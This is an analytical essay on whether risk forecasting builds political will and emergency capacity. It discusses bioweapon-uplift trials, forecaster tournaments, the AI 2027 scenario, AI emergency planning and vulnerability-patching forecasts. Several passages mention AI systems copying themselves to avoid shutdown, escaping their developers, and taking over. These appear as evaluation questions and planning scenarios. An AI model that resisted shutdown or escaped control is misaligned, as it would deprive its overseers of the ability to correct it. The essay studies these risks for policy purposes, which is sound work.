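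Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. These numbers are too small to rule out a useful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through the procedures, though both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

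Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest, but the groups were so small that their lead could be due to chance.

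The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 kept them the same. The median fell only to 0.2%, but the middle half of the estimates now covered a much narrower range.

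Narrowing the range of forecasts can matter more than moving the median. Suppose an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk, and a government would pay $5 million to prevent one death. The safeguard is worth buying if the annual risk is above 0.08%. The median forecaster would have supported it before and after the trial, but a quarter of forecasters began at 0.005% or less, at most one-sixteenth of the threshold. A government whose advisers are this divided can easily put off the decision.

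It is unclear why the forecasters' views converged. They received the trial's results and one another's forecasts at the same time, so some may have learned from the results while others moved towards the group. Accurate forecasting can't explain the convergence, since most of the forecasts had been wrong. Most of those who changed their minds became less worried, so greater consensus won't always increase the will to act, even when the evidence justifies that consensus.

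Argument alone has done much less. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament had incentives to share their best arguments, yet four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when they faced little risk of soon being proved wrong. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

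The organisers tried again in the spring of 2023 with a smaller group. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and asked them to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that arguments made during the project weren't what changed their forecasts.

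The two sides disagreed about how the world works, even though the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to be in similar danger from something more intelligent.

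The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar testing organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would change their views, although theory had not. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

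The 2023 project isn't entirely comparable with the laboratory trial, because its organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed and asked them about a much more distant event. But what the sceptics said would persuade them is consistent with the trial's result. A funder who wants consensus should probably pay for a measurement that both sides have agreed in advance to take seriously, and spend less on debates about existing evidence.

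### A public record

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent attempt to draw attention to a detailed forecast of AI danger. It describes how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), an online commentary, reports nearly a million page visits to the forecast and repeats a report that Vice President JD Vance read it. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecast, says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

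The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a scenario in 2021 that anticipated much of AI's technical progress, and the team cited its earlier forecasting successes. That record may have attracted some readers. But Lifland thinks Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, probably contributed a great deal, and that a story feels more real to people than an abstract argument. The attention therefore doesn't show that forecasters gain an audience by being accurate.

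Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, which is different from the date by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and each later year less would call 2027 the most likely year but put the even-odds date at 2030 or later. At publication, Kokotajlo's even-odds date was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 these had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, and newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back the forecast date for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new even-odds date.

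Events have stayed fairly close to the scenario so far. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and by mid-2026 the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. The team was grading its own predictions, but it recorded clear misses. For example, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario predicted.

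Abramovitch, the critic of forecasting grants, expects the boldest predictions to fail even if given twice as long to come true, and thinks this will make people who work on AI safety look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland replied that he is also quite worried about this but unsure how much harm it would do. In the scenario, most staff at the leading AI company can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027. He guesses that many people would still give the authors some credit if that happened in 2030 instead. He says readers have so far often asked whether events are closer to the scenario than they had expected, which is a fairer test than whether a date was exact. He accepts that readers may be less generous if events start to diverge from the scenario.

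Lifland's reply is most convincing after the threat has arrived. Until then, a late threat looks the same as a false alarm, just as Roulston and Smith's villagers could not have known that the wolf was only delayed. Officials may therefore stop listening in the years when they most need to prepare.

Punishing missed dates also gives forecasters a reason to be vague. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction and said a more precise one would have been better. If officials remember only the misses, a company that says "soon" every year will keep a better reputation than one that names a date, and nobody will be able to tell which understands AI better.

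### Yearly scores

Annual AI forecasting surveys are a more systematic way to learn which forecasters to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the first of these surveys, in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
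| Score on SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench, problems from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The last two rows matter most for political will. AI companies' revenue grew to almost twice what forecasters expected, yet public concern hardly rose. That is one year of evidence against the assumption that rapid progress will alarm the public by itself.

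The survey did little to show whom to believe about the bigger questions. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and his co-author Thomas Larsen came 16th. Both did well, but so did many people with different views. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue.

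Luck also plays a large part when there are so few questions. If 421 people each answered ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin, four or five of them would probably get at least nine right. Most people in the survey did far better than guessing, but it is still risky to read much into the difference between third and thirtieth place.

People have read a lot into it anyway. Lifland, who helps run the survey, has seen some people cite Ryan Greenblatt's and Cotra's second and third places as a reason to listen to them. He pays attention to both, but almost entirely for other reasons. This is modest evidence that a public record gets forecasters more attention, at least among people who already follow forecasting, and that it can do so before the record is long enough to justify that attention.

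Forecasters' track records can help settle an argument about a threat only if accurate forecasters see the threat differently from inaccurate ones, and so far they mostly don't. In the laboratory study, the 15 people who best predicted the trial put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, not far from the overall 0.3%. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no relation to views on the risks to humanity by 2100. An official who believed only the best forecasters would therefore still not know which side to take.

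A good forecasting record on one subject may also be little evidence of accuracy on another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo had expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that nobody can predict politics by extrapolating a trend. This is awkward for officials, who need to know how companies, voters and rival governments will respond as well as what the next model can do.

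### Knowing that others know

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know this too. Common knowledge matters when nobody wants to act alone.

Two AI companies might each have private signs that a planned type of model is dangerous. Delaying it would cost each company $10 million, and each would avoid $30 million of harm only if both delayed. A company therefore gains on average from delaying if it thinks the chance that the other will delay is above one in three. If each is convinced of the danger but puts that chance at only one in five, neither delays. A forecast that both publicly accept could raise each company's estimate above one in three and lead both to delay, even if neither learns anything new about the danger from it.

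Common knowledge won't help if a company gains more by releasing its model while its rival waits. In the example, each company gains $20 million when both delay. If either could gain $25 million by releasing alone, both would have a reason to release, however well they understood the threat and each other. They would need a penalty or an enforceable agreement, which a forecast can't provide.

There are hints that people care what others think about AI risk. In the 2023 project, both groups said that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would be very informative. Lifland says one purpose of the annual survey is to establish common knowledge of how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and he has seen others refer to the results. The survey takes little time to run. He logged 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guesses that his helpers spent between 20 and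 60 more. He still found the decision to run it borderline because he couldn't tell how much difference the survey made.

Learning what others think could also weaken the will to act. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. If worried officials make the same mistake, they would learn from a published survey that they have fewer allies than they thought.

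These hints concern what people believe, and none of them shows a company or government acting because it learned that others saw the same threat. The Five Eyes statement on AI and cyber security may have helped in this way, since every recipient could see that five governments had signed it. If so, the effect came from the signatures and not from a probability estimate, since the statement contained none.

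### Agreement without action, and action without agreement

Some disagreements that look factual have other causes. If an existential catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths. A measure that removed a thousandth of this risk would prevent 9,600 expected deaths, which would justify spending $48 billion at $5 million per death prevented. By this arithmetic, the sceptics and the worried group should support many of the same precautions, even though their estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

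People who oppose such precautions must therefore have other objections. They may doubt that a given measure would work, or refuse, like Abramovitch, to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. They may not want to pay, or may care less about deaths that are decades away. The two groups in the 2023 project gave similar chances of some severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, but the sceptics thought it might take centuries. A better forecast can't settle how much to spend now on a danger to people born in 2400, because that depends on values.

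An official who doesn't want to regulate can also delay by asking for one more study, and better forecasting can make the delay look responsible. Forecasters can make this harder by asking officials to commit to a response before the results arrive. Parry and colleagues similarly asked their forecasters how different results from a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks and only 5% of those without it did, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A government that asks for such a trial could state which safeguards it would adopt after that result. If it can't name any result that would change its policy, the trial won't help it make that decision.

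Officials can often study a threat and act on it at the same time. In the first hospital example, where protection is cheap, the network loses an expected $3 million for each year it goes unprotected. Its managers can buy the protection while they commission the study.

People can also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined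 annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd ranks *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, among the most accurate forecasts.

Averaging many forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not an error that everyone shares, and agreement makes a shared error harder to notice. Always assuming faster progress would not correct for this, because the forecasters in the laboratory study made the opposite mistake. Their new consensus may already be out of date, because it reflects what AI could do for novices in the summer of 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI had raised its rating of the risk that its models would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from medium to high. The median forecaster in the annual survey had given this only a 30% chance.

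CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues against agreeing on a single probability. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Two advisers who agree to report two in six hide from the decision-maker how little they know. Much of the uncertainty about AI risk is of this kind, so it may be more honest for advisers to agree on the range and on which unknown to investigate first.

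### Warnings that undo themselves

A forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 hospital networks a 30% chance of a serious attack. Half of them strengthen their defences, which cuts their risk to 10%, and the others do nothing. On average, 20 networks will then suffer a serious attack instead of 30. A critic could accuse the forecaster of exaggerating by half, even though the forecast was right for the networks that did nothing.

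This is a particular problem for the credibility mechanism, because a forecaster's record looks worse as they persuade more people. Forecasters usually address it by saying what would happen if nobody acted. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues now forecast when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically possible, so their forecasts will not count as wrong if governments slow AI down. But critics will find it harder to hold them to account, because after any slowdown both sides can argue about what would have happened without it.

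A scorer can compare hospital networks that acted on a warning with those that didn't, provided there are enough of them, say 100, and the two groups faced similar risks to begin with. The scorer can't do this for a possible global catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe. The forecaster can build a record only on nearer events that the warning is unlikely to change, such as test results, and accuracy on those questions has not so far shown who is right about the catastrophe.

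### Telling accuracy from the messenger and the incident

Officials who act soon after an accurate forecast may do so because they trust the person who delivered it, or because they have just seen an AI system do something alarming, rather than because of the forecast itself. Nardo describes AI politics as dormant until the middle of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos models showed what they could do to software. Forecasters had warned of such abilities for years. If Nardo is right, the demonstration ended that dormancy after the forecasts had failed to, although the warnings may have helped officials understand what they were seeing.

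A randomised trial could separate these explanations for common threats. A funder could send hospital networks four versions of a warning about the same flaws. Half the networks would learn that the warning came from forecasters with an excellent record, and the other half would learn nothing about the record. Within each half, some managers would hear the warning from a stranger and the others from an adviser they already knew. A year later, the funder would check which networks had spent money on protection. A widely reported attack during that year would affect all four groups alike, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

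About 200 networks, half of them told about the record, would be enough to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise in action from 20% to 37.5%, the break-even point in the hospital example. Separating the record's effect from the adviser's in more detail would take more networks. If the record made a difference only when a familiar adviser described it, the funder should pay for advisers as well as forecasters.

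There are too few governments for a trial like this, so researchers would have to rely on timing and variation in accuracy. The before-and-after record of plans, which could also test FRI's influence, would show whether officials had changed course before any incident occurred. Researchers could also check whether officials pay more attention to a forecaster on subjects where its record is better. Economists found a similar pattern in federal hurricane spending, but they had 31 storms to study. Researchers studying AI catastrophes will have to look for it in decisions about smaller threats.

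## Can response capacity be built without knowing which threat will come?

Forecasters have no track record on AI catastrophes and may never agree about them. A funder could avoid the dispute by paying for capacity that would be useful in many crises. Tested backups help a hospital network recover from ransomware, a fire or a faulty software patch, so its managers can buy them without deciding which is most likely. This case for spending on response relies less on forecasts than any other argument for it, and people made it about other technologies long before they applied it to AI.

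### Bouncing back and changing course

In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers, usually under central control. Resilience means coping with unforeseen dangers once they appear, and learning from them. A government that bans a drug is relying on anticipation. Drug companies that can invent treatments for new diseases give a country resilience.

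Wildavsky considers resilience the worse strategy only if the people in charge know what is coming, when it will come, how to deal with it and how much to do, and then act on that knowledge. If a government had an 80% chance of meeting each of these five conditions, independently of the others, it would meet all five only about a third of the time.

People can learn from a disaster only if they survive it. Wildavsky accepts in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Hospitals can learn from one ransomware attack how to handle the next, but an AI-enabled epidemic could kill millions before anyone learned much. Resilience therefore works best against frequent, limited harms, which are also the ones forecasters can predict best.

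David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, reached a similar position starting from a different problem. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he observed in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a government could have reshaped the car industry cheaply in 1908, when nobody could have predicted that cars would cause smog.

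Collingridge thought that better prediction would not solve this dilemma. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo at little cost. That favours keeping several options open and avoiding projects with long lead times, huge units and heavy capital costs. A hospital network that lets an AI system schedule its operations could follow this advice by keeping the old software working.

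Flexibility costs money, though, and Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that nobody can judge how much to buy without predicting how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Suppose the old scheduling software costs $1 million a year to maintain and would save $15 million if the AI system failed. By the cost-loss rule, the old software is worth keeping if the annual chance of failure is above about 7%, so the managers need at least a rough forecast. Croy concludes that people can usually predict a technology's effects to some degree, and that developers who know very little should pursue a variety of options, including some that are easy to correct.

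### Planning for AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for governments. They object that governments usually predict first and prepare afterwards. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Governments may therefore never plan for a threat whose likelihood nobody can estimate.

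One alternative to predicting the specific threat is capability-based planning, which armed forces and homeland security agencies already use. Planners imagine a wide range of crises, work out what a government would have to do in each, and build the abilities that many of the crises require.

Mengesha and colleagues collected just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the crises that came easily to mind, they divided each class using three either-or questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intends the outcome, whether few or many people have the AI ability involved, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers give eight possible combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring the most severe. A narrow choice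 of scenarios had already distorted planning in the United States, where 12 of the government's 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism and skewed its list of needs towards that threat.

They then listed response capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. Raters answer three yes/no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether the crisis creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

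A government turns these ratings into priorities by choosing a rule. Under each rule below, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
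| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing could replace it |
| Worst case | It passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

Planners do not have to say how likely any scenario is. If the same capabilities rank highest under every decision rule, a government can start building them before its ministers agree about the risk.

### The pilot's results

In the pilot, two kinds of coordination, mobilising a government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Coordination would thus help in many crises but seldom end one, and governments would also need a way to contain a deployed model.

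Some of the coordination would require few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking what working relationships it has with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators.

The agreement between the rules is less impressive than it looks, because two of them are stricter versions of a third. Any capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm test in a scenario also passes the no-regret test there, so rankings under the three rules will tend to be similar whatever the raters think.

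Existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber emergencies, since governments already have people who manage outbreaks and cyberattacks. Governments have much less to draw on for loss of control and concentration of power. Mengesha and colleagues put the gap between what a crisis would require and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyber.

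Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of the pilot's 13 capabilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of carrying out each of the 12, and success in one was independent of the others, the response would work only 28% of the time. A grant that supplied one missing capability would achieve nothing in such a crisis if another was still missing. General preparation is therefore harder to justify for loss of control than for cyberattacks, where a partial improvement still prevents some harm.

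These results are very preliminary. Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of their 65 critical capabilities, rated none more than twice, and did the rating themselves without a panel of outside experts. A complete set of ratings for all 65 would take about 1,800 judgements. When rating a capability, they also assumed that any other capability it relied on would be missing, which may make governments look less able to improvise than they are. They call the numbers illustrative and describe the ranking as tentative.

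Their method also shows only what a government would need, so someone has to find out what it already has. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how heavily a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers what the country could use straight after a shock, such as medical stockpiles or organisations that patch promptly. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists and screening DNA orders.

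In a trial on Australia, the indicators pointed to weaknesses in emergency health supplies and government cyber security. Gandhi and colleagues could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. A funder could still use the indicators to check whether a grant had raised a country's capacity. But deciding how large a medical stockpile should be requires an estimate of how large an epidemic might be.

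### Britain's influenza plan

Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain's pandemic preparations as a cautionary example. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad considered the country one of the best prepared in the world. Covid-19 then killed an estimated 230,000 people there, according to The National (2024).

Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first findings of the official inquiry, concludes that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and focused on influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Mengesha and colleagues add that the preparations did not account for people spreading the disease without symptoms.

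The forecast was partly wrong. Planners were right that a pandemic was a serious danger, but they planned only for influenza, even though the inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. They needed a second scenario, not a more precise probability of influenza. Hallett blames the omission partly on groupthink among advisers and on ministers who heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion.

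Capacity was weak as well. Health and care services were running close to or beyond their limits in normal times. The country had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand in an emergency, and officials had not learned enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks. Hallett judges that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, so a severe influenza pandemic would probably have gone badly too.

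The narrow forecast probably weakened Britain's capacity to respond. In the 2011 strategy, planners gave too little thought to preventing the disease from spreading, and planners who don't expect to stop a disease have little reason to build a large testing system. If they had asked what Britain would need in several different pandemics, they might have noticed the gap without predicting the virus, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Covid-19 is good evidence for planning across many scenarios, but it doesn't show that forecasting is useless. Britain did badly because its planners took one forecast too literally and its services had no spare capacity, and a funder would have to fix both problems.

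### Every plan contains a forecast

A testing system is useful in many pandemics but not in a cyberattack. Even broad capacity depends on some view of what could plausibly happen, because no government can prepare for everything. Mengesha and colleagues chose their four classes because other researchers were already worried about them, and accept that a different team would have produced different scenarios.

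Counting every scenario equally is also a kind of forecast. Suppose the hospital network considers eight possible crises. A shared emergency command centre would help in six, and isolated backups would help in the other two. The unweighted count favours the command centre. But if those other two crises account for 80% of the expected harm, the backups are the better purchase, assuming both options cost the same and work equally well. The managers can reach that conclusion with a very rough forecast. Mengesha and colleagues recognise the problem, but they worry that adding weights would bring back the poor predictions they want to avoid.

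A sensible compromise is to weight some threats more heavily than others only where the evidence supports it. A hospital network can learn from past losses that ransomware is more common than deliberate sabotage by an employee. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping their developers or helping small groups seize power, so a government has more reason to weight those two threats equally.

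The method also doesn't specify when to start paying for a capability. Some capabilities can wait until a danger gets closer, which saves money if it never does, but someone then has to keep watching for signs of the danger. A team that takes two years to train needs at least two years' notice, so a government without forecasters would have to train the team now or risk not having it ready in time.

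### Capacity in quiet years

Response capacity declines when nobody uses it. If a hospital stops holding emergency drills and 15% of its staff leave each year, only 44% of the people it trained will still be there after five years. Equipment also expires, and plans become outdated. Britain's 2011 strategy was nine years old when the government needed it, and the American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s still shaped official lists of needs long after the threats had changed.

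Budgets for response capacity are also vulnerable to cuts. Hallett acknowledges that politicians have to weigh a disaster that may never come against problems they already face. Cutting an emergency service saves money at once, while the extra risk may not show for a decade.

The inquiry recommended a new pandemic strategy and a nationwide exercise at least every three years to test it. Exercises keep people in practice and reveal gaps, but officials must then fix those gaps, which Britain had often failed to do.

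A funder can reduce the decay by paying for capacity that people use every week. Technicians who restore systems after ordinary failures will remember how to do it after an attack, and their managers would notice at once if someone cut the team. Few everyday jobs give people the same practice in responding to a loss of control over an AI system.

Regular public forecasts of the danger may also help protect a budget by giving ministers a reason to keep paying during quiet years. But if forecasters correctly report that the risk is low this year, the finance ministry may cut a team that takes several years to rebuild. To prevent this, forecasters should report the risk over the whole rebuilding period.

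### Acting on bad warnings

An institution that acts quickly on good warnings will probably also act quickly on bad ones. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the World Health Organization correctly judged how widely the virus would spread, but was slow to recognise and report that it was no more deadly than ordinary influenza. Many countries over-reacted. Epidemiologists had learned from avian influenza to act early and decisively, and they applied that lesson to a much milder disease.

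A volcanic eruption in Iceland the following April showed how a strict rule can cause over-reaction. International guidance was for aircraft to avoid any ash, however thin the cloud, so aviation authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace. Within three days, daily flights had fallen by more than 80%. The closure disrupted travel for 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. After five days, the authorities began to reopen the airspace in zones, based on how much ash each contained.

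The aviation authorities had plenty of capacity and will to respond, but they lacked a way to tell dangerous ash from harmless ash. Once they had one, they could respond in proportion to the danger. Spending more to close airspace faster would have made things worse.

Governments could make both mistakes with AI. If officials adopt a rule that any sign of an AI system copying itself requires a shutdown, a harmless test may lead them to switch off a service that hospitals rely on. The danger is greater if the agency ordering the shutdown is responsible only for preventing AI disasters, since it would be blamed for a disaster but not for cancelled surgeries. A government could correct this by giving the health ministry a say in the decision, although consulting more people takes time.

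Collingridge's advice about technologies is also useful for responses. Officials can act on weaker evidence when the action is easy to reverse, such as suspending one customer's access to an AI model for a day. An invasion can't easily be undone if the weapons used to justify it turn out not to exist. A funder who wants quicker responses should therefore fund small, reversible ones first, and expect much better evidence before a government takes a drastic step.

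### Choosing which software flaws to fix

Forecasts can help a limited number of technicians make better use of their time when they face a backlog of unpatched software. Many organisations fix the most severe flaws first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each known flaw out of 10 for severity, but doesn't estimate how likely attackers are to use it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days, with new forecasts every day.

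Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that maintains the system, compares the two approaches using a month of recorded attacks.

| Which flaws to fix | Effort: share of all flaws to fix | Coverage: share of attacked flaws fixed | Efficiency: share of fixes that stop an attacked flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS above a chosen threshold | 6% | About the same | 47% |

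Suppose the hospital network has 1,000 unpatched flaws, typical of the overall mix, and enough technicians to fix 60. If they pick at random from the flaws with a severity of 7 or more, they will fix about four that attackers are going to use, compared with about 28 if they use EPSS. To fix 28 by severity, they would have to patch about 470 flaws, so the forecast is worth as much as a nearly eightfold increase in staff. EPSS scores are also free and public.

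The company that made this comparison has an interest in the result, and an independent test by Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), *Ties at the Top*, found a smaller and less consistent advantage. Martinuz and Ceravolo ranked flaws 30 days after each was published and assumed that an organisation could examine only the top 5%. They then counted how many of these the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws over the next 180 days.

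| Flaws published in | Later added to the catalogue | In EPSS's top 5% | In severity's top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January–March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Picking at random would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group. EPSS caught far more, but both methods together still missed more than half of the dangerous flaws in each period. The 2026 result is based on too few cases to show that EPSS had stopped working.

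In the 2025 group, so many flaws tied at a severity score of 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the severity list. Even the best possible tie-breaking would have caught only nine of the 40. Severity scores are still of some use, since *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that flaws attackers later exploited tended to have higher CVSS scores.

EPSS probably looks better in its makers' comparison partly because they counted every flaw with recorded attacks, including old ones that attackers use month after month. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws already in the catalogue, so EPSS had the harder task of identifying new targets. Its forecasts can improve in the weeks after a flaw is published. A week after one flaw was published in December 2025, EPSS gave it a 3.5% chance of exploitation. After 30 days the estimate was 63.8%, and the flaw entered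 the catalogue in March.

Waiting for a better forecast is risky, though. In the 2025 group, 92 flaws had entered the catalogue within 30 days of publication, more than twice as many as entered it later, and 70 of the 92 had done so within a week. A hospital network that ranked its flaws once a month would often act too late, however good the ranking. Anthropic advises security teams to patch the flaws in the catalogue first and then use EPSS for the rest, and Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* endorses this advice. The flaws in the catalogue are already under attack, so the network doesn't need a forecast to know they are dangerous, and its protection against them depends on how fast its technicians can work.

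Continued investment has improved the forecasts. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 scored 23% better than the previous one, which Martinuz and Ceravolo had tested. The model covers more than 318,000 published flaws, but it can't rank the thousands of unpublished flaws that AI models have found. Its makers can check it against about 12,000 flaws that attackers exploit each month, while forecasters of AI catastrophes have no such supply of cases.
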